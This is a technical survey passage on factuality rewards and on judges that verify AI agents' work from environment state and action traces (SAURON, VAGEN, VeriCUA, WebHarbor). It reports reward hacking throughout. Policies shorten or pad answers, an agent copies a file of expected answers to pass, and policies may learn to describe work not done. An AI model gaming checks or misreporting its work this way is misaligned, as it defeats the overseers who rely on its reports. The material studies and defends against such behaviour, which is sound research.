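If the reward is precision, the share of claims that are correct, a policy can raise it by saying less, because one correct fact scores as well as fifty. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues at Meta saw this happen in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025). When they also rewarded detail, the policy added correct facts that didn't answer the question. Asked who Leon Wildes is, it said he is an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

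Their reward therefore has three parts:

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\,\mathbb{I}[\,y \succ y_{\mathrm{ref}}\,]$$

$F$ is the number of supported claims and $T$ the total number of claims. The second term rewards detail, with each extra fact adding less than the one before. The last term adds $\mu$ if a judge prefers the response to one from a reference model. Across six benchmarks, the hallucination rate fell by an average of 23.1 percentage points, and responses contained 23% more correct facts. The researchers made VeriScore fast enough for training by running its steps in parallel, which cut the time per response from two minutes to under five seconds.

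Amatya and colleagues could not reproduce these gains. In their run, precision on biographies rose from 35.8% to 36.9% and the number of supported facts fell. They used only a tenth of the published training, so their result is weak evidence about the full method. More worryingly, true but irrelevant claims appeared in 36% of the biographies, and the reward rose with the number of such claims.

*Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) rewards a response with the sum of $z_k - \epsilon$ over its claims, where $z_k$ is 1 for a correct claim and 0 for an incorrect one, and $\epsilon$ is a penalty applied to every claim. Including a claim with probability $p$ of being correct adds $p - \epsilon$ on average, so the policy gains only from claims with $p > \epsilon$. Responses that fail separate tests, including one for relevance, receive a reward of −1.

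### One verdict on the whole response

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, October 2025) dropped partial credit. Its binary retrieval-augmented reward (Binary RAR) is 1 if a judge finds no contradiction between the response and the retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise.

They did the web searches before training. They took prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models, and kept those whose replies contained checkable facts. For each prompt, they used the reply as a Google query and saved up to ten pages, discarding prompts with fewer than three. During training, a keyword index returned the eight passages from those pages that best matched the policy's new response. Qwen3-32B then processed the prompt, the response and the passages together and output a verdict. This method was two to four times as fast as using VeriScore.

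The judge is instructed to count a wrong date, name or cause as an error, but not an omission or a statement that the passages don't cover. A response with no errors gets 1, even if it only says "I don't know". A biography with 39 true claims and one wrong birth year gets 0, the same as one with 20 mistakes.

### What an all-or-nothing rule does to long answers

All-or-nothing rules magnify a checker's mistakes. If a checker examines claims one at a time, accepts 97% of true claims, and makes its errors independently, a fully correct answer with 40 claims passes with probability $0.97^{40}$, or about 30%. The checker in the table is also assumed to catch 80% of false claims.

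| Claims in the answer | Passes if all are true | Passes if one is false |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 86% | 18% |
| 20 | 54% | 11% |
| 40 | 30% | 6% |

An accurate answer passes about five times as often as an answer of the same length with a mistake, so training favors accuracy. But it also favors brevity, because an accurate answer with five claims passes nearly three times as often as an accurate answer with 40.

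Real checkers can be much worse than this. Amatya and colleagues had two people label 300 claims, half of which VeriScore had accepted. Among the claims on which both people agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of those it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. If VeriScore had also accepted about half of these claims, it had accepted only about 73% of the true ones. At that rate, an answer with ten true claims would pass an all-or-nothing test about one time in 20.

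Binary RAR partly avoids this problem by checking the whole response at once. A true claim with no supporting passage counts against a response under VeriScore but not under Binary RAR, which removes a common cause of false alarms. The judge also makes only one decision, so the response does not have 40 independent chances to fail. If the judge misreads a passage that bears on three claims, the response fails once. But its instructions still require it to compare every claim with the passages, and each additional claim is another chance to find a false contradiction. Long answers should therefore still fail more often than short ones, though the failure rate probably rises less steeply with length than in the table.

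### Why the drift penalty matters

Nothing in Binary RAR pays for detail, since adding a claim can only lower the chance of passing. What keeps answers informative is the Kullback–Leibler penalty, which charges the policy for drifting from the frozen copy. The standard objective with this penalty has a known ideal solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

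where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. When $r$ is either 0 or 1, all passing responses have their probabilities multiplied by the same factor. If the frozen copy was twice as likely to write one passing response as another, so is the ideal policy. The 2026 conference version of *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* uses a result of this kind to explain why the policy keeps its other abilities. With a graded reward, a response that scores 0.9 gains on one that scores 0.8 by a factor of $e^{0.1/\beta}$. For $\beta = 0.001$ that is $e^{100}$, so the ideal policy would write only responses with the very highest scores, however odd they were.

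The result doesn't prevent training from shortening answers, because short answers pass more often. Suppose the frozen copy writes five-claim and 40-claim answers equally often, all of the answers are true, and they pass at the rates in the table. Then 74% of the passing answers are short, and an ideal policy with a small $\beta$ would write short answers about 74% of the time.

When Chen, Asai and colleagues tested several values of $\beta$, 0.001 produced brief, uninformative responses that rarely contained mistakes but scored badly on AlpacaEval. Raising $\beta$ to 0.003 prevented this. Yet their 8-billion-parameter model stayed informative in the main experiment with $\beta$ at 0.001, so developers probably have to find the right value for each model.

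### Hallucination, abstention and retained skills

The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B. For long answers, which are biographies and descriptions of people, places and other subjects, it shows the percentage of claims that a separate checker found no support for. For short answers, it shows the percentage of questions the model answered wrongly. The last column is the average score on ten tests of other skills, including AlpacaEval.

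| Training | Long answers, errors | Short answers, errors | AlpacaEval | Ten skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9 | 60.6 | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| DPO on pairs chosen by VeriScore | 53.4 | 57.2 | 53.0 | 61.2 |
| Judge's 0–10 rating, no search | 65.4 | 58.4 | 55.0 | 60.6 |
| Graded VeriScore reward | 40.6 | 42.3 | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| Binary RAR | 37.5 | 27.6 | 53.9 | 62.2 |

Rewarding general quality without search made long answers less accurate. Binary RAR reduced errors by 39% in long answers and 54% in short ones. It beat the graded reward by only three points on long answers, nearly all of them from biographies. The two rewards differed more on short answers and on AlpacaEval, where the graded reward lowered the policy's score by 12.5 points.

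The policy mostly removed mistakes from its biographies. The average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6.

The policy learned to abstain on short questions. After training, it declined to answer 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a test of facts about well-known and obscure subjects. Wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8% of all questions, while right answers fell only from about 20% to 18%. If it had declined the same number of questions at random, right answers would have fallen to about 10%. When the researchers told it to guess, it did as well as before training, so it had not forgotten the answers.

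This reward encourages the policy to abstain when it usually guesses wrong, because rollouts that admit ignorance then score higher than the wrong guesses. When the policy knows the answer, all eight rollouts earn 1, so the group gives it no incentive to abstain. An ordinary pass/fail reward gives "I don't know" 0, the same as a wrong answer, and in *KARL* (2026) a policy trained that way never abstained.

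The comparison has some weaknesses. The researchers stopped the graded run after 1,000 updates because its skills were declining, while Binary RAR typically ran for 2,000. They also stopped training if any skill fell by more than 10%, so the skill scores in the table partly reflect the stopping rule. Their graded baseline also seems to have used only VeriScore's precision, without the terms for detail and relevance that the Meta team added to prevent this kind of damage. The researchers did test three variants that each changed one feature of the reward. One used a pass mark of 0.5 on VeriScore, one used the share of claims without a contradiction, and one used a 0–10 rating of the whole response. All three led to worse responses, which is reasonable evidence that the strict verdict on the whole response matters, and not just having fewer reward values.

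### OpenRM searches before it chooses

In Binary RAR, fixed software picks the passages. Hu and colleagues instead trained a judge, OpenRM, to decide what to search for. OpenRM is the 7-billion-parameter OpenReward model that beat much larger prompted judges on long answers.

OpenRM learned from about 27,000 pairs of answers, each with one answer written using a source document and one written without it. The answer written with the document always counted as better, so the pairs needed no human labels. While judging, OpenRM can search a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and a collection of scientific papers. In training, it receives a reward of 1 for choosing the right answer and, only if it does so, up to 0.5 more for choosing suitable tools.

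Without a tool reward, the judge stopped searching and guessed, much as in the verdict-only run that preceded ARBITER. When the judge received the tool reward regardless of whether it chose correctly, it searched far too much. *OpenFC* (2026), which trains a fact-checker to search, limits the incentive to over-search by capping the tool reward at 0.15 and reducing it for redundant calls.

OpenRM chose the better answer in 93% of pairs about Wikipedia topics, 90% about science and 91% about medicine. The medical figure is suspiciously high for a judge with no medical source, which adds to the doubt about whether OpenRM learned to check facts or to recognise answers written from a document. In a published example, OpenRM compares two answers about foreign influences on Romanian culture, searches Wikipedia and gets a passage about Slavic influences. It then chooses the answer with more concrete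 detail, which it could have done without searching, so the example doesn't resolve the doubt.

Hu and colleagues used OpenRM to choose between responses and prepare training data, not to supply rewards during reinforcement learning. On UltraFeedback, a public set of rated responses, it picked the higher-rated response 75.2% of the time, compared with 68.9% for RM-R1, a judge without tools. They then used its choices as preference pairs for DPO, which raised a 7-billion-parameter policy's average score on three knowledge tests from 45.9 to 48.0, compared with 47.1 using RM-R1's choices. But on TriviaQA, the most direct test of factual recall, OpenRM's pairs made almost no difference (50.2 before, 50.1 after), while RM-R1's pairs raised the score to 51.5.

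### A rubric made from search results

A judge that looks only for errors gives no credit for completeness. In *An Efficient Rubric-Based Generative Verifier for Search-Augmented LLMs*, Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025) start from the facts that a good answer should contain, which they call nuggets, and turn each one into a rubric criterion.

A large language model builds the rubric by searching for the question, rewriting the query using each passage it finds, and searching again until it finds nothing new. It then extracts short factual statements, called nuggets, from the passages, merges duplicates, and labels each nugget vital (weight 1) or useful (weight 0.5). A small model, Search-Gen-V, reads the answer a paragraph at a time and judges whether it supports each nugget fully (1 point), partly (0.5) or not at all (0).

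Suppose a rubric has two vital nuggets and one useful one. An answer that fully supports one vital nugget, partly supports the other and omits the useful one gets

$$\frac{1(1) + 1(0.5) + 0.5(0)}{1 + 1 + 0.5} = 0.6$$

The same answer with ten invented facts added would also get 0.6. Binary RAR has the opposite weakness, and a developer could reasonably use both.

Search-Gen-V has 4 billion parameters. Ma and colleagues trained it first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning, using answers to about 3,200 questions and labels from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table gives F1, which combines the share of a judge's labels that are right with the share of true labels that the judge finds.

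| Judge | Held-out questions | Research reports |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Search-Gen-V (4B) | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.73 | 0.61 |

The small judge scores close to one almost 60 times its size. It also helps with short answers, where exact matching rejects correct names written in a different form. Having Search-Gen-V recheck the rejected answers raised F1 from 0.82 to 0.94. However, these scores all measure the accuracy of the judge's labels, and the researchers have not yet used it to train a policy. The rubrics are also slow to produce, taking one to two hours of processing per question.

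### How evidence fails

Search results may be irrelevant. Adding Google to RewardAgent lowered its overall accuracy, and Themis did worse on its Google questions than a reward model that couldn't search. Even a relevant page can mislead a judge. Zheng and colleagues give the example of the claim "Einstein won the Nobel Prize in 1922". Einstein received the 1921 prize in 1922, so a page may contain both years and a judge can easily take the wrong one. Obscure names make for precise searches, and in Zheng and colleagues' tests, accuracy was 80% on low-confidence claims. Medium-confidence claims were the hardest, with 67% accuracy.

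Models also often fail to use what they find. *Beyond Correctness* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2025) found that Search-R1, one of the best-known agents trained to answer questions by searching, made proper use of search results in its reasoning only 56% of the time on questions that needed several steps. Judges may have the same problem. After training, EAVer still accepted 36% to 42% of unsupported claims in two benchmarks, down from about 89% for the same model without search or training.

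When no page covers a claim, a checker that requires support rejects it even if it is true, while a checker that looks for contradictions accepts it even if it is false. To measure the effect of the source, Amatya and colleagues checked the same biographies against Wikipedia instead of the web. Precision fell by about 20 points, and the ranking of the methods changed. The Wikipedia passages supported only two fifths of the claims that web search had supported.

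Binary RAR can miss invented claims because its saved pages come from searches for a reply the policy didn't write. If the policy invents an award that the reply never mentioned, the pages may well contain nothing about it, and the response passes. A policy could therefore learn to make claims that are hard to contradict. The results suggest that this was not the main effect, since the error rate fell even in final tests that required support for each claim.

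Evidence also goes out of date. OpenRM searches a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, so it would favour an answer naming the office-holder at that time over one naming the current office-holder. Ma and colleagues describe a question about the iPhone 17 Pro's camera, where the collection being searched predates the phone. The search returns passages about older models, which look relevant but don't apply to the new phone. Their system therefore discards passages whose dates don't fit the question.

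### Live search or a frozen collection

Searching a frozen document collection is cheaper than live search and makes rewards repeatable. The judge checks every rollout in a GRPO group against the same evidence, so differences in reward come from the responses or the judge, not from changes in the search results. With live search, the same answer might pass one day and fail the next because a page has moved.

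With live search, the reward model can search for the specific claim the policy made, including an invented award. It can also handle facts that change during training. If a country elects a new president halfway through a run, a reward model using saved pages keeps rewarding the old name and marks the new one wrong, while one using live search marks the old name wrong. The policy can't look up the new name, but it can learn to say that its information may be out of date, which is the more useful habit for such questions.

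Live search is now fast enough to use in training, as the Meta team showed by using Google throughout. The number of searches is still a problem, although EAVer shows that a judge can work with far fewer. Zheng and colleagues trained EAVer with a fixed local index and then tested it with live Google results, without retraining, and it was still more accurate than the older checkers. This suggests that a developer could train a policy on saved pages, leaving out questions whose answers change from month to month, and use live search for the final tests and for claims that the saved pages don't cover.

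## Judging agents by inspecting what they did

A search engine can help a judge check a date in a biography, but not a claim such as "I've updated your report". The evidence for that claim is the *state* of the agent's environment, meaning the files, accounts and settings as the agent left them, and the *trace*, the record of what the agent did.

### Why the final message is poor evidence

An agent's final message, or the document it delivers, can be wrong without looking wrong. *Reward Engine* (Feng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a weekly report that states a completion rate of 92% when the source rows give 78%. A checker that tests only whether the file exists would pass this report. A judge that reads the whole report might pass it too, because nothing on the page reveals the error. To catch it, a judge has to open the source rows and recompute the rate.

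A judge that looks only at the state can also be misled. Scale AI, a company that builds training data and tests for language models, describes an agent that had to write two financial risk reports. The agent skipped the analysis, opened the file of expected answers and copied them word for word. The reports looked perfect and passed, and only the trace showed where the answers came from.

A judge can check the state to see whether a booking exists, and the trace to see whether the agent compared prices before making it. Some failures appear only when the judge compares the two, such as when a tool returns a success message for a save that left the stored value unchanged.

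### How SAURON checks a house-fund report

*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes SAURON, a judge from Scale AI and the University of Arizona that uses both kinds of evidence to decide whether an agent's work meets each criterion in a rubric.

In their main example, a user asks an agent to track February's spending and update a report on a house fund. The agent replies only that it has updated the report, but its trace contains 51 events, including 19 tool calls. The rubric has 30 criteria, three of which appear in the table.

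| Criterion | Where the evidence is | What SAURON finds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stored goal for the fund is $20,000 | State | The stored value is $20,000 | Met |
| The saved Amazon total matches the account data | State and trace | The report has $1,147, but the account lookup returned $1,832.48 | Unmet |
| The agent consulted the Chase account before reporting the total | Trace | The lookup came first | Met |

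The saved total is $685.48 too low. A judge could miss this error if it read only the report, where the figure looks plausible, or only the trace, where the lookup is correct.

SAURON reaches its verdicts in four steps:

1. *Grouping.* A small model sorts the criteria into groups of up to 12 that probably need the same evidence. The Amazon and Chase criteria go together because both depend on the same account lookup. The model also writes a short summary of the run, which can guide the search but can't count as evidence.
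2. *Bounded queries.* A separate language model, the investigator, works on each group. It doesn't receive the whole trace or state. It searches for a term, gets up to 20 matches by default, and then reads a particular event or stored value. No query returns more than 24,000 characters.
3. *Checking claims.* The investigator submits each finding as a claim, together with the exact location of its source. The system fetches that source again. It compares simple values mechanically, such as the $20,000 goal. If a claim needs interpretation, a separate model call decides whether the source supports it, seeing only the claim and the cited passage. The investigator's earlier reasoning therefore can't influence the result.
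4. *Verdict.* The investigator proposes "met" or "unmet" and cites its verified claims. The system accepts the verdict only if those claims support it.

If the investigator claims that the agent emailed the report to someone but cites a source the system can't retrieve, the system rejects the claim and returns the reason, and the investigator can try again. If the budget runs out before the investigator settles a criterion, the criterion counts as unmet, with a note that evidence was missing. Every other verdict comes with a list of the claims it is based on, which a person can audit.

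A search that returns no matches doesn't prove that the agent never used a tool, just as ARBITER's failed searches for a counterexample prove little. To check claims that something didn't happen, SAURON's software goes through every recorded tool call.

### Accuracy and cost on 2,586 criteria

Sanayei and colleagues tested SAURON on 100 runs in which Claude Opus 4.8 acted as a personal assistant in a simulated environment. Two people graded 2,586 criteria with access to both state and trace. They agreed on 95%, and a senior annotator settled the rest. About 30% of the criteria were unmet.

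The researchers compared SAURON with several other judges, all using GPT-5.6 Sol as the underlying model. Gandalf, introduced in *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), is an agent with a terminal and a file editor that chooses which files to open. Archipelago compares snapshots of the environment from before and after the run. Autorubric reads only the user's request and the agent's final message.

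In the table, F1 measures how well each judge identifies unmet criteria. A judge that marked every criterion unmet would score about 0.46. Process criteria concern how the agent worked, and outcome criteria concern the result.

| Judge | Evidence besides the final message | F1, all criteria | F1, process | F1, outcome | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAURON | State and trace | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 | $298 |
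| Gandalf | State | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.93 | $388 |
| Archipelago | Changes in state | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.93 | $2,058 |
| Autorubric | None | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.61 | $76 |

The text-only judge is by far the cheapest, but it never scored above 0.70 with any of the eight underlying models the researchers tried. Most of SAURON's improvement over the text-only judge comes from opening the files. Its lead over Gandalf is smaller and is widest on the 411 process criteria, which Gandalf has to grade without the trace.

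Gandalf's 0.90 on those criteria is surprisingly high. Sanayei and colleagues suggest that some actions leave traces in the state, and that a judge can sometimes infer the others from the agent's final message. Relying on the final message is a worry for training, because a policy could learn to describe work it hasn't done.

Access to the evidence isn't enough by itself. An older system, Agent-as-a-Judge, could read both the state and the trace but followed a fixed procedure, and it scored only 0.52. To find out what matters in SAURON, the researchers removed one part at a time and tested it on 860 criteria:

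- Without the trace, F1 fell by 0.15.
- Without the checking of claims, it fell by 0.03, and the cost fell by 40%.
- With the whole trace in the investigator's context instead of bounded queries, F1 rose by 0.01 and the cost tripled.
- With a separate investigation for each criterion, F1 fell by 0.01 and the cost rose by 63%.

The trace contributes most of the accuracy, while grouping and bounded queries mainly save money. Checking claims, which gives the paper its title, adds only three points.

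The comparison probably makes SAURON look somewhat better than it is. The researchers chose its evidence types and search budgets using 50 other runs from the same collection, while its competitors used their standard instructions. All the runs also came from a single model. But the researchers reviewed all 65 cases in which SAURON disagreed with the human graders, and in all but three the disagreement was over how to read the criterion rather than what the evidence showed. SAURON usually interpreted the criteria more strictly. In 34 cases it marked a criterion as failed because of its literal wording or a single clause, while the graders thought the agent had done what was asked.

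### Planted faults

To test whether judges notice false records, Sanayei and colleagues edited other runs from the same collection. They made 637 pairs of faulty and clean versions, covering 13 kinds of fault. In some, they deleted a successful tool call from the trace or replaced its result with an error. In others, they added a claim to the final message about something the agent never did, or kept a finished file but removed the action that produced it.

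| Judge | Faults detected | False alarms on clean versions |
|---|---|---|
| SAURON | 97% | 2% |
| Autorubric, given the full trace | 84% | 13% |
| Gandalf, given the full trace | 74% | 7% |
| Archipelago | 58% | 50% |
| Gandalf | 52% | 43% |

Gandalf and Archipelago did little better than chance in their standard form, which is unsurprising because many of the faults are visible only in the trace. The versions given the full trace are a fairer comparison. They did worst when the trace and the state contradicted each other. When a tool appeared to save a change but the state stayed the same, Gandalf with the trace flagged the clean version slightly more often than the faulty one. SAURON made no mistakes on this kind of fault.

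The faults came from templates, so the test measures how well a judge recognises known kinds of false record. A policy trained against the judge might produce other kinds. Sanayei and colleagues tested SAURON only as a grader and left its use as a training reward to future work. They also warn that text the agent writes into its own files could influence the model calls that check claims. The software page *Gandalf the Grader* presents Gandalf as a source of rewards for reinforcement learning, but these experiments tested only its grading.

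Real errors are harder to find, especially without a rubric written for the task. On TRAIL, a set of traces in which people marked agents' mistakes, SAURON searched for 21 general categories of error without access to the state. On general assistant tasks, it correctly identified the location and category of 44% of the errors in an average trace, compared with 25% for Gandalf. On programming tasks, the figures were 10% and 6%.

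Planted faults can also test a check before anyone relies on it. Feng and colleagues' system writes checks for each new task. A new check may read the wrong column of a spreadsheet, so the system first runs it on labelled examples, some correct, some with a deliberate error and some near misses. It accepts a repair to a check only if the check still correctly judges every example it judged correctly before. Each check returns its evidence with the result, such as an expected 78% and an observed 92%. When an agent used these checks to revise and select its work, the share of office tasks it completed in all three runs rose from 45% to 54%. However, language models labelled the examples, so a mistake they consistently make would survive the testing. Feng and colleagues haven't used the checks in reinforcement learning.

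### VAGEN operates the computer to check the result

Some agents use a computer as a person would, by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. Their traces are mostly screenshots, which may not show whether a file was saved or a setting took effect. A judge can check by using the computer too.

Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe such a judge, VAGEN, in a paper that shares its main title, *Agentic Reward Modeling*, with the RewardAgent paper. VAGEN is a prompted model, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the main tests, with no training of its own. It starts with the cheapest evidence and stops as soon as it has enough:

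1. It looks at the last screenshot and a summary of the agent's actions.
2. If the result is unclear, it looks at earlier screenshots of its choice.
3. If that isn't enough, it probes the environment by running shell commands or Python, or by using the mouse and keyboard. To check whether an agent bought a book, for example, it can open the shop's order page.

Checking is often much easier than doing, since buying the book takes many steps and reading the order page takes few.

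The summary leaves out the agent's plans and explanations, because a weak agent's account of its own work is often false. In tests of two simpler judges that read screenshots, adding the agent's own text lowered accuracy from 86.7% to 85.3% for a weak agent but raised it from 83.7% to 84.7% for a stronger one.

The main test used OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks in which fixed checkers determine whether the agent succeeded. Like other checkers, these reject some correct answers, such as a photo of Mount Hua that the agent named "Mount Huashan.jpg". Two people reviewed the stronger agent's runs that were marked as failures and agreed that 34 of them, about a fifth, had succeeded.

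Measured against the corrected labels, VAGEN correctly judged 92.9% of the stronger agent's runs and 93.4% of the weaker one's. A judge that saw only the task and the last screenshot was correct on 73.8% and 79.8%. Removing VAGEN's probing tools lowered its accuracy on the stronger agent from 83.1% to 78.5%, measured against the uncorrected checkers. Both earlier screenshots and live probing therefore contribute to its accuracy.

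The researchers also used the verdicts as rewards to train UI-TARS-1.5-7B, the weaker agent, with GRPO on 6,000 synthetic tasks with 16 rollouts each. Its success rate on OSWorld rose from 22.4% to 34.3%. It reached 30.5% when trained with ProRe, another judge that probes, and did worse with judges that only looked at the record. This is good evidence that a more accurate judge trains a better policy, since the researchers changed only the source of the reward. But the training required 96,000 verdicts from a commercial model, and the cost of that many verdicts is significant.

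### When checking changes the evidence

Suppose an agent edits a slide but forgets to save the file. If the judge clicks "Save" while looking around, it turns a failure into a success. If the task was to leave one email unread, the judge can undo the agent's work just by opening the email to check it.

The simplest protection is to work on a copy. Gandalf starts only after the rollout has finished, examines a temporary copy of the agent's files, and runs under a separate user account that can't modify the originals. This works well for files, but it misses unsaved edits and open dialog boxes, which exist only in the running program. A snapshot of the whole virtual machine could preserve those too, but Cui and colleagues found that snapshots were slow to restore and took up a lot of storage.

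In some experiments, Cui and colleagues instructed their judge, VAGEN, not to write files, delete anything or change settings, and had a second language model check its actions. This kept the environment intact, so the judge could examine it several times and take a majority vote. Accuracy was only slightly lower without the restriction, so VAGEN evidently did little damage even then. Restricting the judge's permissions is still safer than relying on instructions, and Cui and colleagues recommend running it in a sandbox with limited permissions.

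The problem is worse when training the judge. GRPO would need to compare several verdicts on the same state. An agent's task can be restarted many times from the same point, but the judge has to start from the state that one particular run left behind. Repeating the agent's clicks may not recreate that state, and the judge may alter it while probing for the first verdict.

### How VeriCUA learns from one attempt

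*VeriCUA* is designed for a judge that gets one attempt at each state. It trains a small judge and pairs it with a larger, frozen model called the probe. The judge reads the agent's actions and latest screenshots, writes three to five conditions for success, and marks each as satisfied, violated or unresolved. If any condition is violated, or all are satisfied, it gives a verdict. Otherwise, it sends the probe into the live environment to check the unresolved conditions and report what it finds. The judge can send the probe twice, for up to 15 steps each time.

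The judge therefore has to learn what to ask the probe to do. In one task, every slide in a presentation needed speaker's notes. GPT-5.4, prompted to act as the judge, asked the probe to compare every slide, and the probe kept scrolling without reaching an answer. The trained judge asked the probe to look for one slide without notes, which was enough to prove failure. Another task depended on whether Presenter Console was off. The trained judge named the menu containing the setting, and the probe found it in two steps. With only the setting's name, the probe took nine steps and never found it.

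Training starts with about 1,270 examples from a larger model, Kimi K2.6, all with correct verdicts. Reinforcement learning follows, with a fixed checker recording the right answer before the probe touches anything. The reward depends on whether the judge used the probe:

| Verdict | Without the probe | With the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1.0 | +0.7 |
| Incorrect | −0.7 | −0.3 |
| Unresolved or invalid | −1.0 | −1.0 |

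Suppose the judge would be right with probability $p$ if it stopped now, and with probability $q$ if it probed first. Stopping earns $1.7p - 0.7$ on average and probing earns $q - 0.3$, so stopping pays more when

$$p > \frac{q + 0.4}{1.7}$$

If probing would make the judge 90% accurate, the judge should stop rather than probe once it is more than 76% sure. The reward therefore trades some accuracy for less probing.

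Since there is no group of verdicts on the same state, the update compares each reward with the average over a batch of different rollouts. An easy rollout can therefore give the judge a positive advantage that depends little on how well it checked, though this effect should average out over many batches.

The table shows how often each judge agreed with the benchmarks' checkers. The trained judges learned only from desktop tasks.

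| Judge | Desktop | Phone | Web |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAGEN's procedure, 4B model | 65.3 | 70.3 | 56.3 |
| VeriCUA's procedure, untrained 4B model | 73.7 | 73.5 | 61.5 |
| VeriCUA's procedure, GPT-5.4 with examples | 81.4 | 66.3 | 58.5 |
| VeriCUA, trained 1B model | 77.1 | 75.5 | 62.3 |
| VeriCUA, trained 4B model | 82.0 | 77.5 | 62.8 |

The trained 4-billion-parameter judge matches GPT-5.4 on desktop tasks and beats it on phones, while using roughly half as much of the probe's output. On the web, its lead over the untrained model is too small to mean much with only 100 runs, and 63% is a poor score for a pass/fail verdict. VAGEN's low scores show that its procedure depends heavily on a strong model. All these figures measure agreement with checkers, which may reject valid solutions.

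Training a policy on the verdicts produced small gains. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter agent with GRPO and counted the tasks it solved at least once in four attempts. The count rose from 123 to 132 of 280 tasks (43.93% to 47.14%), compared with 128 when the untrained judge supplied the reward. On tasks that involve several applications, which the agent hadn't trained on, the count rose from 13 to 17 of 74.

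Probing also may not have contributed much to this gain. While the agent was training, the judge tried to use the probe in only 4.28% of its decisions, so nearly all the rewards came from reading the record. The trained judge was still a better source of rewards than the untrained one, wrongly failing 4.6% of successful rollouts compared with 10.0%.

### An auditor that can't overrule the checker

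A developer who already has a fixed checker can use a judge to look for the checker's mistakes. *WebHarbor* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this with 3,518 tasks on 153 rebuilt websites. One task is to log in to a copy of a property site, create a collection called "Austin top picks", and add exactly two named homes.

For each task, a person writes a checker and a rubric. The checker runs first and gives the official result. It compares the site's database before and after the run, and fails the agent if a requested change is missing or anything unrelated has changed. It may also check the agent's answer and the pages it visited.

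An agent judge then enters the same sandbox. It receives the rubric, the full trace and the screenshots, and it can inspect both versions of the database, the website's code and the checker's own code. It labels the attempt a success, a failure or a broken task, explains its verdict and notes any disagreement with the checker. The verdict can't change the official result, so the checker stays repeatable, while the judge can notice a correct answer in unexpected words or a step taken in the wrong order. The researchers used the disagreements to choose their test set, keeping only tasks on which the judge and the checker mostly agreed.

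The table gives the pass rates on the 306 test tasks for some of the agents.

| Agent | Checker | Agent judge | Same verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 86.7 | 95.4 | 90.3 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 36.8 | 43.4 | 92.5 |
| 4B agent before reinforcement learning | 29.1 | 35.5 | 90.6 |
| 4B agent after reinforcement learning | 30.0 | 41.5 | 87.0 |

The judge gave every agent tested a higher pass rate than the checker did. The OSWorld review suggests that some of the extra passes are valid solutions that the checker rejected, but nobody reports having reviewed these disagreements by hand, so the judge may also have passed some incorrect solutions.

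The researchers trained the 4-billion-parameter agent using rewards from a simpler judge instead of either verdict. This judge, GPT-4.1, read the final answer, the list of actions and three recent screenshots. On two public benchmarks graded by language models, the trained agent scored 21 and 23 points higher than the model it started from. It gained much less on tests where programs check the state, 0.9 points on WebHarbor's own test and 2.7 on WebArena. One possible reason is that the agent learned to produce runs that look successful to a judge reading the record. Another is that the first two benchmarks consist mostly of looking things up, which may be easier to learn than changing a database correctly.

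## How judge errors and costs affect the trained policy

If WebHarbor's agent learned to produce runs that only look successful, it learned this from its judge's mistakes. Whether a policy learns from such mistakes depends less on how many bad responses the judge accepts than on which ones. A more careful judge makes fewer mistakes but costs more to run, and reinforcement learning requires a judgment on every rollout.

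### When the errors are spread evenly

Suppose a judge passes good responses at rate $t$ and bad ones at rate $f$. If a policy's responses are good with probability $p$, its expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[r] = pt + (1-p)f = f + p(t-f)$$

Suppose a judge passes good responses with probability $t$ and bad ones with probability $f$, and a fraction $p$ of the policy's responses are good. With a perfect judge, $t = 1$ and $f = 0$, so the average reward equals $p$. With $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.1$, the average reward is $0.1 + 0.8p$. A policy that improves from 20% good responses to 60% then gains 0.32 in reward, from 0.26 to 0.58, instead of 0.40. The errors shrink the gain by a fifth, but a better policy still always earns more on average. It earns less only if $t < f$, when the judge passes bad responses more often than good ones.

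Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this means for GRPO. Subtracting the group's mean removes the constant $f$, and the average advantage of a good response exceeds that of a bad one by

$$\frac{t-f}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}, \qquad q = f + p(t-f)$$

where $q$ is the share of all responses that pass. When half the responses are good, the difference is 1.6, compared with 2.0 for a perfect judge. When only 1% are good, it is 2.6 instead of 10, because 92% of the responses that pass are now bad. Evenly spread errors therefore do most harm on hard prompts.

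In this model, the policy eventually reaches the same accuracy as with a perfect judge whenever $t > f$, and judge errors only slow training. False negatives slow the end of training most. Doubling a long training run cuts the remaining share of bad responses to a quarter with a perfect judge, but only to half if the judge rejects some good responses.

Rad and colleagues tested the model by corrupting the rewards of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen policy that was learning to write Python. As predicted, training switched from helping to harming at $t = f$. But real runs end before the errors average out. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that this policy scored 20.8 with clean rewards, but with $t - f = 0.3$ it scored 16.0 when most of the errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives. Tolerance for errors also varies between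 policies. In another of the surveyed studies, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy reached 72.0% on MATH500 with the rewards reversed on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% without errors, while an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy collapsed at 30%.

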